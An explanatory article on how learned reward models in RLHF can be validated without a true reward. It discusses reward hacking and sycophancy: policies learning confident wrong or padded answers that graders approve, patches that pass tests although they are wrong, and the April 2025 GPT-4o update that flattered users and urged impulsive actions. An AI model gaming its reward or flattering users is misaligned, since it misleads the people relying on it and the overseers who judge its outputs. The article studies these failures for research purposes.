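# Validating learned reward models when no ground truth reward exists

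## What a reward model is and why its true target cannot be observed

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. AI developers use one when they cannot write their objective as a program. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can compare two attempts and pick the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model on many such choices, then use its scores to train a second system, the policy, which is usually a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three processes: people judge outputs, developers fit a reward model to the judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce outputs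 that score well.

People normally check a measuring instrument against a better one. Reward models are hard to check because developers train them for lack of a better instrument.

### From choices to scores

Training starts with comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

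To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it, every response has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(y1) and r(y2) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

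P(y1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2))))

Suppose the model scores the first response 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a labeller picks the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.20 if the labeller picked the first response and 1.70 if the labeller picked the second. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

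Adding 100 to both scores makes them 102.0 and 100.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.82. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that any quantity that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't change the loss, the accuracy on pairs, or the ranking of responses to that prompt. The comparisons therefore contain no information about whether a response that scores 7 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 3 on another. (A model fitted to numerical ratings is different, because the ratings help set the level of its scores.) The InstructGPT team had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. An added constant is the simplest ambiguity, and formal results describe larger families of reward functions that the same data cannot distinguish.

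Comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognise that actions of type A are worth 1. They recognise that actions of type B are worth 10 in only 40% of cases, and value them at 0 in the other 60%. B is worth at least 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's.

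The scorer comes in two common forms. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small added layer that converts its final internal state into one number. A generative reward model, also called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict, often after some written reasoning. The two forms can use the same mathematics. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a generative model with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, treating the reasoning as an unobserved step before a final token such as "Yes". Validating either form raises the same question, because in both cases the output stands in for somebody's judgment.

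### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters do not change. Increasing n widens the search for whatever the reward model scores highly.

Policy gradient training changes the policy's parameters. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses that scored above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. The main versions differ mostly in the baseline. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. RLOO uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO uses the average score of all the responses to the prompt, including the one being compared, and usually divides the difference by the spread of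 those scores.

Either method moves the policy's outputs away from those of the starting policy, and KL divergence measures how far. It is the average, over responses generated by the optimized policy, of each response's log probability under that policy minus its log probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and about 2.3 if the optimized policy gives each of its own responses ten times the probability that the starting policy did. The labels mostly cover responses resembling the starting policy's, so the further the policy moves, the more the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, as the InstructGPT team did. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without such a penalty often produce nonsensical text.

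That is an extreme case of overoptimization, the stage at which further gains in proxy reward (the score the policy is optimized for) leave the true reward flat or falling. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a system does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the true reward. Experiments have plotted how both rewards change during optimization, using a fixed reward model in place of the true reward.

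A related quantity, regret, is the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward. If a policy trained on the true reward would average 0.9 true reward and the policy trained on the proxy averages 0.6, the regret is 0.3. Both definitions depend on the true reward, which nobody can normally measure.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

People use "ground truth" to mean at least three things: the labels that developers collected, what the labellers would choose after reflecting with full information, and what the designers intend. These can differ completely.

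For example, a student might ask a company's homework tutor, "I rolled two dice and at least one is a six. What is the chance that both are?" The tutor's policy generates three responses. The first explains fluently and confidently that the answer is 1/6. The second gives the correct answer, 1/11, with a full solution (eleven of the 36 possible rolls contain a six, and one of those is a double). The third withholds the answer and asks the student to list the rolls that contain a six. A labeller with a minute per item picks the first response, but would pick the second after working through the problem. The company wants the third because its product is meant to teach. A reward model that perfectly reproduces these quick labels will train the policy to give students wrong answers in a confident tone.

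There is good evidence that labels differ from considered choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions without a settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In experiments on two preference datasets, they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The "ground truth" for nearly a fifth of those prompts therefore depended on a filtering decision, though this does not prove that the remaining annotators were right. They accept that annotators probably do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better. They worry mostly about value-laden judgments, where even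 consistent annotators may be answering different questions because one reads "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

More labels will not necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can push their choices in a consistent direction, and that the reward model is then likely to learn this shift. Suppose labellers would normally split evenly between two responses, but a fifth of the labels come from people whose state makes them 30 percentage points more likely to pick the blander one. The probability of picking it rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and a reward model that fits this probability exactly gives the blander response a reward 0.24 higher. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 0.24 more precise. Labellers with plenty of time can still fall far short of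 full information. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

Labels have also differed from designers' intentions in documented cases. During training, the InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from judgments that didn't reflect its designers' priorities. The labellers also had to guess what users wanted, because they had not written the prompts. Labels can also differ from designers' intentions when no humans do the labelling. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the Gemma language model labelled responses under the guidance of the constitution for Claude, a document of principles that explicitly discourages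 sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels nonetheless gave sycophancy a positive weight. The developers could see this only because they had built the score from named criteria that included sycophancy.

When the data come from many labellers, it is also unclear whose considered choice the target refers to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling their comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. Pooling produces a single score that reflects how the developers sampled and combined the judgments.

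The available checks measure different gaps. Agreement with human judgments kept out of training measures how well the reward model reproduces labels. It shows the distance from labels to considered choices only if the held-out judges know more than the original labellers did, as a mathematician marking the dice answers would. In a game or simulation where designers have written down the intended reward, researchers can measure the whole distance between it and the learned score, but such settings don't need a reward model. An experiment in which a second reward model replaces the human judge can show what happens when a policy optimizes an imperfect copy of a judge, but not whether the judge was right.

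Disagreement among several reward models shows where the labels leave the score undetermined, but models that all learned from labels favouring 1/6 will agree on 1/6. Designers can check scores against their intentions directly by changing one attribute of the input at a time. The tutoring company does not need to know the correct score of any response to know that a more confident tone should not raise the score of a wrong one. Inspecting a model's internals might show that its score depends on confident phrasing, but somebody still has to decide whether it should.

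### Tasks with an exact verifier

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned reward model by comparing a mathematical answer with a key, running code against unit tests, or checking a formal proof. Developers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method removes the labeller's opinion but not the difference between the reward designers intend and the reward the checker gives.

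*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the errors that result. Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still passed. Even Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

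People can find and count the errors in these proxies, which they cannot do for a preference model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same 250 tasks under two reward signals, one from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate suite of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points in the main experiment, but the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. The runs were short and the models small, so this mild effect on ability may not carry over to larger models. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that roughly half were actually wrong. The audit was possible because Zhang had more tests and could settle what they left open by checking how a program behaves, whereas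 there is no larger test suite for choosing between a full solution and a hint.

### The problem as Casper and colleagues state it

Several methods can judge a learned reward function directly if the true one is known. But developers mostly use reward modelling when it is not known, and Casper and colleagues write that this makes direct evaluation impossible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the standard methods, several of which need a known reward function. One trains a policy on the learned reward and scores its behaviour with the true reward, another estimates the same score from stored data, and distance measures compare the learned function with a known one. Without the true reward, people can only inspect the learned function or the behaviour it produces, and test whether its scores are consistent.

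So developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by optimizing a policy against it and having people judge what the policy generates. Casper and colleagues raise two objections. First, the result depends on the optimization, which is expensive and noisy and involves many ad hoc choices, such as the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation. It is unclear how much different choices would change the verdict on the reward model. Second, the evaluation relies on human approval, as the training does, so failures in the two will be correlated. In the tutoring example, a policy trained on the hurried labels gives the confident 1/6, equally hurried evaluators approve of it, and the reward model passes.

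In their survey, Casper and colleagues class the evaluation of reward models as a "tractable" problem, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF. That seems right for the expense and the noise, which more runs and more careful comparisons can reduce. It is harder to accept for the correlated failures, because the survey also classes as "fundamental" two problems that affect any evaluation consisting of human approval: people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well, and outputs can mislead them.

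## How the choice of optimizer changes the verdict on a reward model

A trained policy can perform badly because the reward model was wrong or because the training went wrong. Anyone who judges reward models by the policies they produce has to tell these two cases apart, which is rarely possible from the finished policy alone.

### The test, step by step

The tester freezes the reward model so that its scores stay the same. They choose a starting policy and a set of prompts, then run an optimizer for some number of steps, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. They save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during the run and pick one at the end. The chosen policy answers a fresh set of prompts, and people, a language model or a set of benchmarks grade the answers. A high grade counts in favour of the reward model.

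*EnGRICH* (2026) compares four methods of training a generative reward model in a well-controlled experiment. The team trained one policy on each of the four frozen reward models, using GRPO for 100 steps with the same initial policy, prompts and settings. Evaluators independent of all four reward models graded the results. Only the reward model differed, so any difference between the policies that exceeds chance must come from it. But the experiment establishes this ranking only for GRPO, 100 steps and that initial policy. If two of the reward models would swap places after 200 steps, a comparison at 100 steps could not reveal it.

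A single bad result can come from a flawed reward model or from the way the policy was optimized. The curve of proxy reward during training helps a little in telling these apart. If the proxy reward never rose, the optimizer failed to find the responses that the reward model favours, and the tester has learned little about whether those responses are good. If the proxy reward rose while the grades fell, the reward model gave high scores to bad responses. Even then, a tester who had stopped earlier or penalised divergence from the starting policy more might have got a good policy from the same reward model. Good results are ambiguous too, because a weak optimizer may never reach the responses that the reward model overrates.

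### Settings that change the result

The same reward model can look weak or strong depending on how strongly the optimizer holds the policy near its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with online DPO. In this method, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model picks one, and the update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. A larger coefficient, β, holds the policy closer to its starting point. They graded the policies with a larger, fixed judge and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. With the same reward model throughout, the best checkpoint rated 357 at β = 0.1 and 1122 at β = 0.002.

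The choice of checkpoint can reverse a comparison between reward models. Raychev and colleagues also compared a generative reward model that reasons before its verdict with the same model after they had trained it on preference labels. The policy that learned from the version trained on labels peaked at 803, higher than the other policy's peak, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other's 542. The extra training improved the reward model if the policies are compared at their best checkpoints, but made it worse if they are compared at their last.

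The best stopping point also depends on the policy, so no fixed step suits them all. Under one reasoning reward model, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run, one with 4 billion peaked at about step 320, and one with 8 billion peaked at about step 130.

The choice of algorithm can also change the verdict. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, compared PPO with three algorithms that don't use its additional network. All four optimized the same kind of reward, but PPO finished about 0.09 below the other three, which were within 0.018 of one another. Someone who tested the reward only with PPO would have rated it lower.

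Chance also affects the verdict. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares policies trained under differently calibrated rewards and finds differences about as large as the variation between repeated runs, which is 1 to 2.5 points. A single run there can take two days or more, so repeating each one is slow. *PoEM* (2026) proposes predicting the outcome of training on a new reward by mixing policies already trained on other rewards. When the new reward combines the old ones, the mixture recovers most of the gain in reward from real training. This prediction takes less compute than training, but it depends on the training recipe as much as the real outcome does.

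### Best-of-16 and PPO on the same reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of two optimizers. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time. For questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the model has to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

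RewardBench 2 found that a reward model's score on its benchmark predicts how useful the model is for best-of-n sampling. In the experiment, one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. The experiment deliberately used a fairly weak generator, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that a reward model's choice made little difference. The 0.87 therefore applies when the responses vary enough in quality for the choice to matter.

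For policy gradient training they used PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They graded each policy on nine tasks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1, and reported the best checkpoint found across several settings. Six of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (as the policy) | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
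| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu, poor model | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu, worst model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark does identify terrible reward models, some of which Malik and colleagues had made by training on reversed labels. Above that level, PPO results stop improving as benchmark scores rise. Among reward models that shared the policy's origins and its training prompts, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies scoring about 60.

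The last two rows depart from this plateau. One reward model was trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The other was built from Llama Instruct, whose post-training differed from the policy's. This second model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and ranked first in best-of-16 selection, but a tester using PPO would have rejected it, because the policy trained on it ended only 0.4 points above the starting policy, the third-worst result in the set.

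The experiments don't establish why a reward model's origin matters so much. Malik and colleagues reran the reward models of different origin with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained, so a badly chosen penalty is a less likely explanation, but they still used only one algorithm and one starting policy. Reporting the best checkpoint also makes every reward model look slightly better, because it hides any late decline. In practice, a developer needs some trustworthy grade to know when to stop training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading that reward model.

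A benchmark can predict best-of-n results poorly, and less well than it predicts PPO results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what suits a particular user, and also ranks the same models by their results under best-of-16 and PPO. The benchmark's rank correlation with these results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations are higher than those of the two benchmarks it was compared with, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

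### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradient training also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much those distances can matter. Its central quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over responses the policy generates to a prompt.

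Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, for a variance of 0.25. Another scores them 0.01 and −0.01, for a variance of 0.0001, and its more extreme scores all fall on responses that the policy hardly ever produces. Both models rank the pair correctly, but under the second, each response scores almost the same as the baseline, so the update hardly changes the policy. Rescaling both models' scores to a common range doesn't help, because the second model's scores for rare responses already span that range.

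Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or proxy, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the second model's variance is 2,500 times smaller, so the lower bound on training time is about 14 times longer. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly under a perfectly accurate reward model and fast under one that gets nearly every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model succeeds because it scores one good response far above everything else. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to produce. The second and third theorems assume a very simple policy with one adjustable number per response, and all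 three assume exact gradients.

Their experiments suggest the effect also occurs in real language models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several proxies of varying accuracy. Another proxy compressed the true reward's scores but kept their order, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. It did worse than proxies that got only about two thirds of comparisons right on the policy's own responses. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed proxy, and they note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models.

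For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect proxy beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall. A short test therefore tends to favour reward models that spread their scores widely, while accuracy matters more in a longer test. But for best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

They also trained several starting policies on four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy, so training on it produced the largest rise in its own score. It did not produce the largest rise in true reward because it was inaccurate.

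### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find that some errors have no effect on policy gradient training and a few speed it up.

A policy assigns each response a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case they study, where changing one response's logit has no direct effect on another's, the logit of a response y grows at the rate

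π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. The formula gives two reasons why an error might not matter. If the reward of a bad response is wrong but still below V, the second factor stays negative and training pushes the response down anyway. If the policy almost never produces the response, the first factor is close to zero and its reward hardly affects anything.

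The formula also shows how a correct reward can hold training back. In the homework tutor example, with the rewards from Shang and colleagues' simulations, a hint is the best response and earns 1, a correct full solution earns 0.8, and a wrong answer earns −1. Suppose the starting policy gives a hint 1% of the time, a full solution 20% of the time, and each of 79 wrong answers 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. If the reward model wrongly scores the full solution −1, the average is −0.98.

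| Response | Starting probability | Logit growth, true rewards | Logit growth, full solution scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0.01 | 0.0162 | 0.0198 |
| Full solution | 0.20 | 0.2840 | −0.0040 |
| Each wrong answer | 0.01 | −0.0038 | −0.0002 |

With the true rewards, the logit of the full solution grows about 17 times as fast as that of the hint because the policy produces it more often. The hint's probability falls at first, since its logit grows more slowly than the probability-weighted average of about 0.054. Once the policy gives full solutions nearly all the time, its average reward approaches 0.8. The hint's logit then grows at a rate equal to its advantage of only about 0.2 multiplied by its tiny probability, so training stalls. With the erroneous score, the hint is the only response whose logit grows, so the policy moves directly towards it.

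Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the starting probability of the best response shrinks. But this depends on how the responses are related. The mediocre response need not block progress if it resembles the best one, so that learning one also promotes the other, but if learning one makes the other less likely, the policy may never reach the best response.

They saw a similar stall in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave it either half a point for each constraint it satisfied or one point only if it satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, the model could learn only that one from half points, but it learned both with the stricter reward. They also found cases where half points worked and the stricter reward failed, so the starting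 probabilities alone do not determine which reward works better.

The guarantee for rare responses covers only a fixed length of training, and the probability below which an error is provably harmless shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This matters for overoptimization because an overrated response that is rare enough to ignore in a short run may not be rare enough in a long one.

### Harm-aware accuracy

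If some errors are harmless, a better metric might ignore them. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy for examples that each contain a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and one or more rejected responses y⁻. It is the share of examples for which

max r(x, y⁻) < max{ r(x, y⁺), V(x) }

Here V(x) is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which the tester estimates from samples. Ordinary ranking accuracy uses the same formula without V(x). Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, which ordinary accuracy counts as an error. Harm-aware accuracy also counts an error if the policy's own responses average 0.3, but not if they average 0.5, because training will then make the rejected response less likely anyway.

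The same reward model can therefore have a different score for each policy, which seems right given the results above. But the formula can miss an error that matters, because it counts an example as correct whenever the rejected responses score below the policy's average, even if the preferred response scores lower still. If the preferred response is the best one available, training pushes the policy away from the response it should learn.

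To test the metric, they trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on each of 13 reward models, three times each, and measured the gain in true reward, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware score usually lost less of the attainable gain. The rank correlation still stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as the theory might suggest, did not consistently help.

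Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results: rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward, and benchmarks often lack the prompts and responses that matter in training. Consistent with the second reason, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain markedly worse than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set did. Even a metric computed for a specific policy on that policy's training prompts leaves most of the outcome unexplained.

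### Reward models that fail a new policy

The dependence on a particular policy was visible before most of this work on language models. In an earlier form of preference learning, a policy and a reward model are trained together. People compare pieces of the policy's behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Researchers usually reported how well that policy performed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

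One of their environments was HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run, where they knew the true reward and generated the comparisons from it. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training budget, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. With larger budgets, the original policies performed better but the new ones performed worse. A tester who judged the reward models by their original policies would therefore have preferred the ones that produced the worst new policies.

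McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the comparison data. A well-trained policy usually performs well, so most of the comparisons at the larger budget were between two good runs. A new policy starts by acting randomly, and the reward model had few comparisons to guide its scores for that behaviour. The researchers did not see the same clear trend in a simpler environment with few states, and they warn that methods that reduce the problem in small experiments may not work in large ones. Developers of language models seldom start a policy from random behaviour, which makes this exact failure less likely. But they regularly replace their policies, and a new policy may produce responses that the old comparisons never covered.

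### When the trained policy is the right test

Defenders of the policy-based test can reply that the policy's quality is what counts, because people will use only the policy. McKinney and colleagues accept a narrow version of this argument. A developer who only needs a policy that works passably in the exact training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. They argue that such a developer has learned a policy with some help from a reward function, and shouldn't claim to have learned a reward function.

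The defenders are right when a developer is choosing a reward model for one fixed pipeline. The verdict's dependence on algorithm, starting policy and prompts does no harm if the developer will use the same ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes such a choice, in which the developers trained their own policy with reward models of different sizes and compared the results. Reward models with better RewardBench scores did not always produce better policies. A reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer and longer responses, while one with 72 billion kept length much more stable. The larger model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the choice made less than 1% difference on coding.

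The test can also expose differences that accuracy misses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy in the same set-up with each of two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved and the other collapsed. Judging by its written reasoning, the reward model behind the collapse more often reached the right verdict for a reason that didn't match a reference explanation (59% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, against 40% for the other model). It might, for example, prefer the more compassionate of two replies because it used bullet points. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' results, while a measure that also required a matching reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.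 These correlations come from a small group of reward models, several of them the researchers' own, in one training set-up.

Raychev and colleagues also found accuracy misleading. Reward models that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed story pairs than ones that answered immediately, but the policies trained with them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight settings, the exception being the smallest policy. Razin and colleagues' explanation doesn't carry over directly, because online DPO uses only which response won and ignores how far apart the scores are. The two kinds of reward model had also been trained by different methods, so the result does not show that reasoning itself is harmful. The test would still have shown a developer planning to use one of these set-ups which kind of reward model trained the better policy, whereas choosing by accuracy would usually have led to the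 worse one.

A developer who relies on this argument has to treat the test as covering the whole pipeline, including the rule for picking a checkpoint. One run per reward model is too few if repeated runs with the same reward model differ as much as runs with different ones. The verdict also no longer applies once the policy, the prompts or the length of training changes. Metrics that researchers select because they predict how trained policies perform, including harm-aware accuracy and the measure of matching reasons, also depend on the conditions under which those policies were trained.

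The defence fails when the question is whether the reward model expresses what its designers want. A company that publishes a reward model cannot test it in every pipeline its users might have. A researcher comparing methods of reward learning wants to know which one recovers the intended reward, but a difference in score variance could determine which one performs best. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) explicitly aims for reward functions that are aligned with the true one, as opposed to reward functions that can train policies, so it compares how the learned and true functions rank a varied set of behaviours. Training policies in its environments would also take too many resources. The comparison covers bad and middling behaviour, which a test of the best policy would leave out, but it requires a known true reward.

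A good policy does not show that the reward model will withstand more optimization. Suppose a company trains an AI tutor with a reward model that gives its highest score to wrong answers that open with a certain flattering phrase. The starting policy uses that phrase once in a million responses, so a run of 100 steps may never sample it. The company sees clear, correct explanations and approves the reward model. It then uses the same reward model to train next year's tutor for ten times as long, which may be long enough for the policy to discover the phrase and learn to give wrong answers.

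## When the policy is judged by the same human approval that trained the reward model

The correlated failures that Casper and colleagues warn about would remain even if every developer used the same optimizer and could repeat runs for free. If labellers and judges share a mistake, the reward model is trained to reproduce it, and the judges then count it in the model's favour during the test.

### A worked example with 100 comparisons

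Suppose labellers compare 100 pairs of answers. They pick the better answer in 80 pairs, and in the other 20 they pick the worse answer because it is longer. One reward model scores the better answer higher in all 100 pairs, so it agrees with the labellers on 80. Another has learned to reproduce the labellers' choices, including their 20 mistakes, so it agrees with them on all 100.

Suppose a policy generates the same two answers to each of the 100 prompts and returns whichever one the reward model scores higher. Both reward models favour the same answer on 80 prompts. On the other 20, the quality model favours the better answer and the habit model favours the longer, worse one. The developer shows these 20 pairs to the same labellers, who again pick the longer answer every time. The habit model's policy wins 20–0, although its answer is worse in all 20 pairs.

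Random errors would not produce this result, because labellers would make them on different pairs the second time. Training can also spread the flaw, since a trained policy can produce new answers. If it learns to return a padded, worse answer to 50 prompts and the labellers still prefer padding, it wins all 50 comparisons.

### How optimization enlarges a mild bias

A bias in the labels can be slight and still end up dominating the policy's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens for one flaw, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. They start from the usual objective, the reward minus c times the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes it gives each response y a probability proportional to

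π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / c)

where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability and r(y) the reward.

Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and labellers pick the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores agreement 0.41 higher than correction. With c = 1, the optimized policy agrees with the mistake 39% of the time. With c = 0.2, which penalizes divergence less, it agrees 76% of the time. If the same labellers compared this last policy with the starting one, they would prefer it about 55% of the time, assuming they choose at random when both responses agree or both correct. The developer would see a modest improvement even though the policy agrees with the mistake more than twice as often as before.

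More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimization makes a behaviour more common exactly when responses that show it score higher on average than those that don't. Under strong optimization the highest scores matter most, so a few extremely high-scoring examples of a behaviour can be enough to make that behaviour more common. If the starting policy almost always corrects the mistake, optimization has little agreement to amplify.

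They then looked for this pattern in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew, and on the others it produced less. Because correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, an average over all prompts could hide the large minority where agreeing with the error scored higher.

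### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, offline evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so the same kind of feedback helped both to train the model and to approve it.

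Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' feedback, but decided to trust the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

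A *New York Times* investigation, as summarized by the technology news site The Decoder, describes a more specific warning. In that account, a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had named the problem, but in both the company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its own specialists.

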